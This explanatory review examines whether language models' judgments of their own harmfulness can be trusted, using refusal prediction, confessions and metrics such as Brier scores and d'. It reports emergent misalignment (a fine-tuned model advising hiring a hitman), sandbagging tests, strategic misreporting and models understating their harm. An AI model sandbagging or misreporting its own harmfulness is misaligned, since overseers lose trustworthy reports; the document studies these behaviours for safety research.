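# How far a language model's judgments about its own harmfulness can be trusted

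## What a model is asked when it judges its own harmfulness

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Its developers then train it further to be useful and to refuse requests whose answers could hurt someone. The model can also answer questions about its own conduct fluently, and researchers have begun to check how accurate those answers are. A self-assessment is any judgment a model gives about its own harmfulness, whether about its general character, an answer it has yet to write or one it has already written.

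A chat model might be asked three different questions about its own harmfulness. "Are you harmful?" is about its disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across all the situations it may meet. "Will you refuse this request?" calls for a prospective judgment, about an answer it has not yet written. "Was that answer harmful?" calls for a retrospective judgment, about an answer it can already read.

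Each question has its own line of research. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether they were harmless or harmful. They used four forms of the question: a choice between two words, a rating scale, a number, and an indirect version in which the model answered something unrelated in one of two languages, one standing for "harmless" and the other for "harmful". Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction. For the retrospective question, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About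 Confessions*, describe a method from OpenAI. After answering, the model writes a second text, called a confession, that lists what a good answer should have done and states whether its answer did each of these things.

A model can get one of these questions right and another badly wrong. The clearest case comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every solution contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to suggest that users with marriage trouble hire a hitman and to assert that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model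 gave none. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests, so such a model could predict all its refusals correctly and still be wrong if it called itself harmless.

Training a model on one kind of self-judgment does not seem to teach it the others either. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models to predict features of their own next reply to a given prompt, such as its second word. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, improved from 45.8% to 73.6% accuracy on kinds of behaviour held back from training. But its descriptions of how it behaves across whole classes of situations barely improved. Their correlation with its measured behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Blandfort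 and Pawar tentatively suggest that this is because the next reply takes shape inside the computation that produces it, so training only has to connect a report to something already there, whereas a tendency spread over many situations does not appear in any single computation.

The accuracy of a model's answers about its disposition can also depend on whether the question comes in the same session as the behaviour test. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers about their own sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, matched their behaviour when the question and the test shared a session, but did not match it at all when the two came in separate sessions. Their answers about honesty matched their behaviour in both cases.

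### Why anyone would ask

Asking a model about its own harmfulness takes one prompt, whereas testing its behaviour over a long task with tools requires someone to build the setting, run it many times and grade the results. Blandfort and Pawar note that such tests cover only a small fraction of what a deployed model may encounter. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend asking models about their harmfulness during and after fine-tuning, as a complement to behavioural tests. That seems sensible because fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas (emergent misalignment), and a developer who fine-tunes a model on code has little reason to test its marriage advice.

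The answers might also help testers find harm that they would otherwise miss. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses them this way in a safety audit. The model is asked what manipulation it would find hardest to detect, and what combination of pressure and framing would most likely push it into doing something it shouldn't. A second model, the auditor, receives the answers before it probes the first. The audit is then scored on whether the auditor designed attacks from the self-report and whether the predicted failure occurred. An answer in words can also give more detail than a yes-or-no detector. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trains models to report hidden objectives, argues that simple classifiers that read a model's internal workings can indicate that a bad objective is present, but not what it is.

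Gondil also proposes using the predictions for triage, by sending a request to a human reviewer whenever the model is unsure whether it will refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its prediction the top confidence rating for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those, so people would have had to review only the other 15%. The scheme depends on reliable confidence ratings. Llama 3.1 405B was right in only 76.3% of the cases where it gave the top rating, so nearly a quarter of the predictions that skipped review would have been wrong.

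### Monitoring, control and performance

The terms for analyzing these judgments come from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops activity at the object level. For a student learning foreign words before an exam, judging that a word has not yet been learned is monitoring, going back to study it is control, and the number of words recalled in the exam is performance.

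In the case of harm, performance is how harmful the model's outputs are. Monitoring is the model's judgment of how harmful they are, and control is what it does based on that judgment, such as refusing or rewriting.

Any of these can fail while the others work. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model recognised every harmful request in a test designed to get past its safeguards but still answered most of them, so its monitoring was flawless on that test while its control was poor. A model that refuses everything has control without monitoring. Its prediction "I will refuse" is always correct, even though it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Because high accuracy alone proves little, researchers separately measure how well a model's judgments distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

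The timing of a judgment also matters. Nelson and Narens distinguish three kinds of prospective judgment in people: how easy something will be to learn, whether they will remember it later, and whether they know something they can't currently recall. The three do not correlate highly, and Nelson and Narens infer that they may draw on different aspects of memory. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) compared looking back with planning ahead in language models, using tasks unrelated to harm. It measured the first by how selectively a model withdrew its wrong answers, and the second by how often it chose to answer without first asking for a hint. Across 20 models, the two measures correlated at only 0.17. With so few models, that figure is very uncertain, and the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Cacioli puts more weight on individual cases such as Claude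 Sonnet 4.6, which was the best of the 20 at withdrawing wrong answers but almost never asked for a hint.

Nelson and Narens also treated introspective reports as behaviour to explain and to check against other behaviour. This is like pointing a telescope at known objects to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts, instead of trusting the view as an early astronomer did. A language model's statement that it is harmless should be treated the same way.

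### How a self-assessment comes out right or wrong

When a model correctly judges its last answer harmful, it may simply have read the text, as any competent judge could. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example from outside safety. They asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is, was high or low. Gemini cannot look up the setting, but at a low temperature it inferred the right answer from the consistency of its recent replies. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting caused the report, but anyone with the same replies could have drawn the same inference.

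A model can also predict its own behaviour from general knowledge. Chat assistants usually refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and a model that has learned this from its training text can predict its own refusal without knowing anything specific about itself. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this across nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations. They showed the models the exact test items and asked how often they themselves would behave in a given way. The models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.28.

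The remaining route is access to the model's own activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has the same weights as when it wrote the answer and can draw on the activations from writing it, including reasoning that never appeared in words. If this helps, the model has privileged access, meaning it can report something about itself that an outside observer with the same text could not establish as reliably. They leave open how much it helps, but propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's.

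How a model reaches a judgment about its own harmfulness matters a great deal to someone deciding whether that judgment adds anything, because a separate judge can read text and apply general knowledge just as well. It makes no difference to a user who only wants a warning.

A harmful model that answers "I am harmless" may simply lack the information. This ignorance is rarely obvious, because the training data contain so many human accounts of inner life for the model to imitate. When Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing.

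A model may also have usable information but lean toward one answer regardless, which is bias. Blandfort and Pawar found that, on the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate to be 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of a generic AI agent. A model can be biased the other way, too, and call too many things harmful.

A model is dishonest when it has the correct information and gives an answer that contradicts it. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic behaviour may misreport its misalignment even when it can detect it. So far, developers working on confessions mostly see ignorance instead. Barak and colleagues find that confessions fail more often when the original fault came from genuine confusion than when it was intentional, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* likewise attributes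 most errors to honest confusion. Both describe models that OpenAI had trained to confess, so they are weak evidence about models without that training.

Blandfort and Pawar observe that an invented account, a sincere but second-hand self-description and a consistent false report can all produce the same transcript. They tried to separate withholding from ignorance with a list experiment, a survey technique in which the respondent states only how many items on a list apply, so that no single admission can be identified. Where direct questions had failed, the list experiment recovered nothing either. This is evidence against simple withholding, but they concede that their methods cannot fully rule out strategic misreporting.

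### What stands in for actual harm

Researchers need something to compare a self-assessment with before they can call it right or wrong. None of these studies measures actual harm to people, so each uses a proxy for it.

Often the proxy is a score from a judge model, a language model that receives a prompt, the answer and a set of criteria, and rates how harmful the answer is. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) shows that these criteria vary widely. Some judge prompts cover only whether the content is unsafe, while more recent ones also cover whether it is relevant and useful to someone with bad intentions. Vaugrante and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers from 1 to 5. They collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept only the most harmful answer to each, to capture each model's full potential for harm. A model that answered a prompt safely nine times out of ten could therefore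 score as severely harmful on it. If that model described itself as mostly harmless, it would look mistaken by this measure, even though an average would support its description. The judge was also related to the models under test, and whether judge models are reliable at all is a separate question.

Gondil used refusals instead, counting how often a model declined a request across several wordings. The results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal, because Claude and GPT models often turn down part of a request and help with the rest. Gondil's main analysis counted these partial refusals as refusals, and GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time. Counting only full refusals, with the same predictions and answers, lowered the figure to 56.8%. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a model can refuse a harmless question. Some studies use a cruder method,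 searching the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but Ding and colleagues point out that an answer can open with an apology and then give the harmful content.

Other studies set up a situation with one specified kind of misbehaviour and record whether the model engages in it. One test used by Barak and colleagues is for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training in confession, the model seemed to confess less on this test than before. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model had admitted to submitting wrong answers but had not explained why, and the scoring required the reason.

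## Calibration, resolution and bias in safety labels

Suppose a model gives each of its outputs a probability of being harmful, and a trusted judge then grades the same outputs. The probabilities serve as safety labels, which can be calibrated without having resolution, or the reverse. They are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that 30% of the outputs labelled 30% turn out to be harmful. They have resolution if harmful outputs tend to get different labels from harmless ones.

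Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. Labeller A puts the chance of harm at 1% for every output. Labeller B puts it at 30% for 200 of the outputs, 80 of which are harmful, and at 10% for the other 9,800, 20 of which are harmful. A is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the outputs are harmful. B is badly calibrated, because the correct figures for its two groups are 40% and about 0.2%. But B's labels are much more useful to a reviewer who has time to read only 200 outputs, because the 200 that B rates highest include 80 harmful ones. A rates every output the same, so a reviewer using A's labels would have to pick 200 at random and would find about two harmful ones.

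### How the usual scores rank the two labellers

A standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups the outputs by label, takes the gap between the label and the share of the group that is harmful, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ / nₖ − Pₖ|

Here N is the number of outputs, Pₖ is one of the labels, nₖ is the number of outputs that received it, and oₖ is the number of those that are harmful. If the labels can take any value, researchers first sort them into bins and use each bin's average label as Pₖ. A is the better labeller by this measure. Its ECE is 0, while B's is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.098, or about 0.098, almost all of it from the 9,800 outputs labelled 10%.

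*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a similar example for factual questions. One model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right, so its ECE is zero. Another gets 80% right, and is 95% confident in its right answers and 60% confident in its wrong ones. Its ECE is worse, even though its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, takes some account of resolution. It is the average squared difference between the label p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one:

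Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. In Cacioli's example, the more useful model has the better score, at 0.074 against 0.09. But of the two safety labellers, B is more useful and still scores worse, at 0.0164 against 0.0099 for A.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts, which makes it clear why B loses. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the split as:

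Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (oₖ / nₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (oₖ / nₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Here ō is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful, which is 0.01. The "reliability" term has a misleading name because it measures calibration error, so lower is better and a perfectly calibrated labeller scores zero. It uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares them. Resolution measures how far the harm rate in each group lies from the base rate, whatever numbers the labeller attached to the groups. Uncertainty depends only on how common harm is, so the labeller cannot affect it.

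| | A | B | B relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used | 1% | 30% and 10% | 40% and 0.2% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0096 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0164 | 0.0068 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

B gains 0.0031 from its resolution but loses 0.0096 to poor calibration. Changing "30%" to "40%" and "10%" to "0.2%" wherever they appear removes this loss and cuts B's Brier score to about 0.0068, well below A's. Siegert shows that, in general, the reliability term equals the improvement in the Brier score from replacing each label with the harm rate observed for it. Relabeling can't help A in this way, because A gives every output the same label and would still do so if the number changed. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts,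 state that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

A developer can often repair a badly calibrated model's labels afterwards, but not if the model can't tell its harmful outputs from its harmless ones. This is a good reason to look at resolution first.

Relabelling requires enough graded outputs, though. B's corrected figure of 0.2% is based on only 20 harmful outputs among 9,800. Siegert also warns about forecasts with nearly as many distinct values as cases. If every output had its own label, each group would contain one output and have a harm rate of 0 or 1, so the relabelled forecasts would look perfect on the graded outputs but be worthless for new ones.

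Murphy's resolution term compares the labels with a very weak alternative, quoting the base rate every time. Siegert points out that this overstates the value of forecasts when a better alternative is easily available, and the same applies to self-assessment. In Siegert's example of European summer temperatures, a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature was already better than the long-run average, and using it as the baseline cut the measured resolution of the ensemble forecasts nearly in half. For a model judging its own outputs, the obvious alternative is a separate judge model reading the same text.

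### Ranking, thresholds and bias

The AUROC measures resolution using only the order of the labels, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output has a higher label than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A's labels always tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For B, the harmful output has the higher label in 79% of pairs and the two tie in 21%, which gives 0.79 + 0.10, or about 0.89. Relabelling does not change B's AUROC because it keeps the labels in the same order (40% is above 0.2%, just as 30% is above 10%).

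AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so it can be perfect even when they are badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who is 100% confident in every correct answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. The ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would trust answers that are all wrong.

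The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that shows what happens as a user moves the threshold for raising an alarm. At each threshold there are two rates to plot:

hit rate = harmful outputs flagged / all harmful outputs

false-alarm rate = harmless outputs flagged / all harmless outputs

If a user flags every output that B labels 30%, the hit rate is 80 / 100 = 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 120 / 9,900 = 0.012. Lowering the threshold to 10% flags every output and makes both rates 1, while raising it above 30% flags nothing and makes both 0. A user who relies on B's labels and flags only what is "more likely harmful than not" will never flag anything, even after the 30% label is corrected to 40%, because 40% is still below one half.

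The usual way to get resolution and bias from a single pair of rates is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set out the model. Each case produces some amount of internal evidence. For harmless cases the evidence follows one bell curve, and for harmful cases it follows another of the same width, further to the right. The judge says "harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and the position of the criterion relative to the point midway between them is c:

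d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. It is 0 for 0.5, about 0.84 for 0.80 and about −2.25 for 0.012. B's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 2.25, or about 3.1, which is high. Its c is about 0.7, and a positive value here means that B leans towards "safe".

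The meaning of c's sign depends on which event counts as the signal. Gondil applies the same formulas to refusals, so a hit is a refusal that the model predicted, a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen, and a negative c means a bias towards predicting refusal.

A bias is not always a fault. If B had a finer scale behind its two labels and moved its criterion to the neutral point (c = 0), it would catch about 94 of the 100 harmful outputs instead of 80, but it would also flag about 600 harmless ones instead of 120. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful output than to check a harmless one, which d′ does not measure.

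Some common statistics confuse bias with resolution. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that the correlation between confidence and accuracy changes with a person's tendency to give high or low ratings. Someone who rates every answer "low confidence" will show no correlation even if they know which answers were wrong. A correlation between a model's harm ratings and its actual harm has the same weakness, which matters for models trained to describe themselves as harmless.

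The formula for d′ also relies on the two bell curves having equal width, and one pair of rates can't show whether they do. If they do, a d′ of 3.1 on a fine-grained scale would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.99. B reaches only 0.89 because it uses just two labels, which produce many ties. If a labeller flags everything or nothing, z is infinite and d′ is undefined, so researchers must adjust the counts slightly before calculating it.

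### When harm is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A labeller that calls every output safe is right 99% of the time. Labeller B flags 200 outputs, including 80 of the harmful ones, so it is right in 80 + 9,780 cases, or 98.6%. B is therefore less accurate than a labeller that finds no harmful outputs.

Meteorologists met this problem in the 1880s, when John Finley issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, Finley claimed to be right between 95.6% and 98.6% of the time, but always forecasting "no tornadoes" would have been right 98.2% of the time. His forecasts still had value. *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, calculates that their hit rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by 52 percentage points. With a single threshold, that corresponds to an AUROC of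 0.76, compared with 0.5 for always forecasting "no tornadoes".

The same thing happens with current models. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's replies agreed with its actual success on 90.71% of questions, the highest figure of the three commercial models. But it answered 92.68% of the questions correctly and claimed to know the answer 96.34% of the time, so most of that agreement would be expected from the two high rates alone. Saying yes every time would have given slightly higher agreement. Its d′, which measures how well its replies distinguished questions it got right from those it got wrong, was the lowest of the three at 0.68, so choosing a model by raw agreement would have meant choosing the one with the least informative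 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest agreement, 81.87%, and the highest d′, 0.95.

Rare events also make the phrase "miss rate" ambiguous. B passes 20 harmful outputs as safe, which is 0.2% of all outputs but 20% of the harmful ones. In signal detection theory, the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the labeller misses, or 1 minus the hit rate. A company could truthfully report the 0.2%, and a reader might think its labeller catches 99.8% of harmful outputs when it catches 80%. Misses as a share of all outputs also fall when harm becomes rarer, even if the labeller is no better at finding it, and a labeller that never flags anything would miss only 1% of all outputs.

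A low false-alarm rate can also mislead. B flags only 1.2% of harmless outputs, but because there are 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one, its false alarms outnumber its hits, and only 80 of its 200 flags (40%) are right. This share, usually called precision, depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the 10,000 outputs were harmful and B's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, B would flag about 4,000 harmful outputs and 61 harmless ones, so over 98% of its flags would be right. If only one output in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

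Precision depends on the base rate of harmful outputs, so a study that tests a model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs can report nearly perfect precision for labels that would mostly be false alarms in ordinary use. Brier scores from tests with different base rates are not directly comparable either, because the score's uncertainty term is 0.0099 when 1% of outputs are harmful and 0.25 when half are. Hit rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and AUROC do not depend on the base rate in this way, but they do depend on which cases the test includes. A test made up of bomb recipes and cake recipes will give a higher d′ and AUROC than one made up of borderline requests, and Gondil finds that d′ for predicted refusals drops substantially near the boundary.

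### Allowing for how hard the task was

Resolution also depends on how well the subject did the task. Psychologists usually study metacognition by giving people a first-order task, such as deciding which of two patches is brighter, and then asking how confident they are in their decision. As Fleming and Lau explain, someone who is guessing cannot sort right answers from wrong ones, because the right answers are right only by luck. On an easier task, the same person would have more evidence for both the decision and the confidence rating, so the ratings would have a higher AUROC even if the person's self-monitoring had not improved.

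Applying the d′ formula directly to confidence ratings does not solve this and creates another problem. This method counts high confidence in a correct answer as a hit and high confidence in a wrong answer as a false alarm. But if the evidence for the original decision follows bell curves of equal width, the evidence for correct and incorrect decisions does not, so d′ can still change with the subject's general confidence. Park and colleagues use this kind of d′ for their trivia questions. They also calculated AUROCs from some of the open models' underlying probabilities and found the same improvement from their training method.

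Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, introduced a measure called meta-d′ to deal with both problems. In their signal detection model, an ideal observer uses all the evidence behind the original decision and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the criterion, c. For such an observer, d′ and c determine how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually seen.

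In an example from Maniscalco and Lau's 2014 chapter, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 and no bias gives high confidence to 59% of its correct answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Suppose a person with the same d′ also gives high confidence to 14% of wrong answers, but to only about 35% of correct ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce those ratings, so the person's meta-d′ is 1, half their d′ on the task.

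The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is the M-ratio. At 1, the confidence ratings use all the evidence that went into the decision, and at 0.7, Fleming and Lau would say that 30% of it was lost. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets values above 1 as a sign that confidence draws on information that the original decision didn't use. This could easily happen when a model rereads its finished answer before judging it, since it then has a second look at the evidence.

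The correction can change which model looks better. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, and asked for confidence on a five-point scale. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across models and tasks, the AUROC of the confidence ratings, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, largely followed d′ (a correlation of 0.9). DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing, because DeepSeek's task was easier, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio.

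That distinction may not matter to someone deciding which answers to trust, because the AUROC describes how useful the ratings are in practice. The M-ratio is more relevant to the scientific question of how much a model's monitoring adds to its performance, though it is an imperfect correction. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures and found that strong dependence on task performance was common, and that most measures gave inconsistent results when the same people took the test again.

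A more basic obstacle for most questions about harmfulness is that the M-ratio divides by d′, which requires a first-order task with two possible responses. A model that writes a page of advice has not chosen between two options, and its answer might be harmful in many ways or in none.

Cacioli raises the same objection for open-ended factual questions. Researchers can still apply the measure by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and the ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. When Cacioli calculated the ratio for four models, it mostly reflected differences in the widths of their bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Servajean and Servajean are more willing to relabel answers this way, but they agree that it may break the measure's assumptions. Cacioli's objection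 seems decisive, since a ratio that is near 1 by construction cannot show that a model monitors itself well.

The M-ratio could still work for some safety tasks where the model makes a two-way choice, such as labeling requests harmful or harmless and then rating its confidence. Refusing or complying is also a two-way choice, as long as partial refusals are rare. But Fleming and Lau assume that all cases are about equally difficult, so that differences in confidence come from noise inside the observer. Safety prompts vary widely in difficulty, so a model could get good resolution just by being less confident about requests that look hard.

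*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) offers a measure that does not rely on bell curves. It measures how much knowing the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer was correct. Cacioli uses a version that divides this reduction by the total uncertainty, so useless ratings score 0 and ratings that remove all the uncertainty score 1. Applied to the 10,000 outputs, with harm in place of correctness, the measure shows that B's labels remove about half of the uncertainty about which outputs are harmful, and A's remove none. B gets the same score before and after relabelling because the score does not depend on the numbers on the labels. But the measure does not correct for how hard the harmful outputs were to recognise, so it reflects the usefulness of the labels more than any skill at self-monitoring.

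### Resolution across outputs and across models

Everything so far concerns resolution across the outputs of a single model, which is what someone needs to decide which answers to withhold or review. A developer comparing several versions of a model may instead want to know whether the versions that rate themselves as more harmful really are, which is resolution across models. Researchers measure this by taking one self-rating and one measured harm rate per model and checking whether the two rise together across models.

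A model can contribute to one kind of resolution while lacking the other. Suppose ten models have different harm rates, and each labels all its outputs with its own rate, as A does. The labels would rank the models perfectly, but no model's labels would help a reviewer pick out its harmful outputs. Now suppose ten models each give their harmful outputs higher labels than their harmless ones, but all call themselves "harmless" when asked about their general character. A reviewer could use these labels to find harmful outputs, but the identical self-descriptions would not help a developer rank the models.

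Pooling outputs from different models can make the models seem able to tell their own harmful outputs from harmless ones when they can't. Suppose one model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful, and labels each one 1% likely to be harmful. Another produces 10,000, of which half are harmful, and labels each one 50% likely to be harmful. Each model's AUROC is 0.5. But if a researcher pools all 20,000 outputs, the AUROC is 0.82, because most of the harmful outputs come from the model that gives the higher label. To test whether models can tell their own outputs apart, researchers need to calculate the AUROC separately for each model.

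A model gives a single overall answer to "Are you harmful?", so with that question alone, researchers can only test resolution across models. Vaugrante and colleagues made this kind of comparison with self-ratings from different versions of GPT-4.1. Researchers can measure resolution within each model by asking "Will you refuse this request?" or "Was that answer harmful?", because the model gives a separate answer for each case.

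Fleming and Lau describe the same limit in research on people. If someone rates their own memory as 8 out of 10 and then does badly on memory tests, they might be reluctant to admit weakness or unable to notice it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by collecting a rating for each answer instead of one per person. The same doubt arises when a harmful model calls itself harmless in a single self-rating.

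If every model rates itself as 0.15 less harmful than it really is, ranking the models by their self-ratings still gives the correct order. But if some models understate their harm more than others, perhaps because their developers trained them harder to sound safe, the ranking can be wrong even if each model separates its own harmful and harmless outputs well. Each model also supplies only one point for measuring resolution across models, so a study of twelve fine-tuned models has twelve points, even if it grades thousands of outputs from each.

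## How monitoring comes apart from performance, in people and in models answering factual questions

For decades, psychologists have asked people to judge their own memory, eyesight and choices, and then checked those judgments. They often find dissociations, where performance changes but the person's judgment of it does not, or the reverse. Researchers have recently found similar patterns in language models answering factual questions.

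### Predicting one's own memory

People learning a list of words can predict fairly well which ones they will remember. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that they infer this from cues rather than directly sensing how strong each memory is. The cues include how easy a pair of words looks to learn ("cow–milk" looks easier than "citizen–fox"), how often the person has studied it, and how familiar it feels. Predictions made this way are accurate only if the cues correlate with what people actually remember.

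In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) tested whether font size, which has almost no effect on memory, changes how well people expect to remember words. Twenty students saw 42 words one at a time, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point type, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recalling each one. Among the 36 words analysed, the small ones got an average rating of 48.6 and the large ones 60.8, but the students recalled both equally well. In further experiments, large words still got higher ratings after students were explicitly warned that font size hardly affects memory. The difference disappeared when Rhodes and Castel made the large words harder to read, which suggests that the students had mistaken easy reading for good learning. *The contribution of metamemory beliefs to the font size effect* describes another possible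 cause, a belief that large words are more memorable.

Experience with the test did not help much either. Another 28 students studied and recalled two lists. They predicted they would recall 47% of the first list and recalled 20%, then predicted 32% for the second and recalled 23%. They were much less overconfident on the second list, but they still rated the large words higher, by about as much as before.

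Koriat found that practice can improve resolution while making calibration worse. Sixteen students studied 50 word pairs, predicted their recall of each and took a test, then repeated all three steps with the same list. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points the second time but their predictions rose by only 16, so average underconfidence grew from about 5 points to 18. Their resolution, measured as the rank correlation between predictions and recall, rose from 0.58 to 0.67. A second group, who got a new list the second time, changed in much the same way, so part of the effect may come from practice at the task rather than from knowing the words.

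Koriat attributes the growing underconfidence to people comparing the items on a list with each other and overlooking whatever affects the whole list. He describes a 1997 experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which people studied related word pairs until they had recalled them twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. People later remembered the unrelated pairs better, although they had predicted they would remember the related ones better.

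### Explaining one's own choices

People can also be wrong about why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked.

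Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what usually causes what. In one study they cite as evidence, some students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* with a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read it without. The description had no measurable effect on the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers could have given their reports without special insight into their own reactions.

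Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different from introspecting on the decision itself.

Later evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic, and then say how much each feature had mattered. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between stated and actual weights averaged 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. Other participants,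 who saw all of someone's choices and earned money for accuracy, stated that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

This makes it hard to argue that people only apply general theories to themselves, though they may also be remembering what they usually look for in a home, without observing the decision as they make it. The two sets of results are compatible because Morris and colleagues asked about features that people were deliberately comparing, while Nisbett and Wilson tested an influence that the shoppers had not noticed and found implausible.

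### Equal performance, unequal insight

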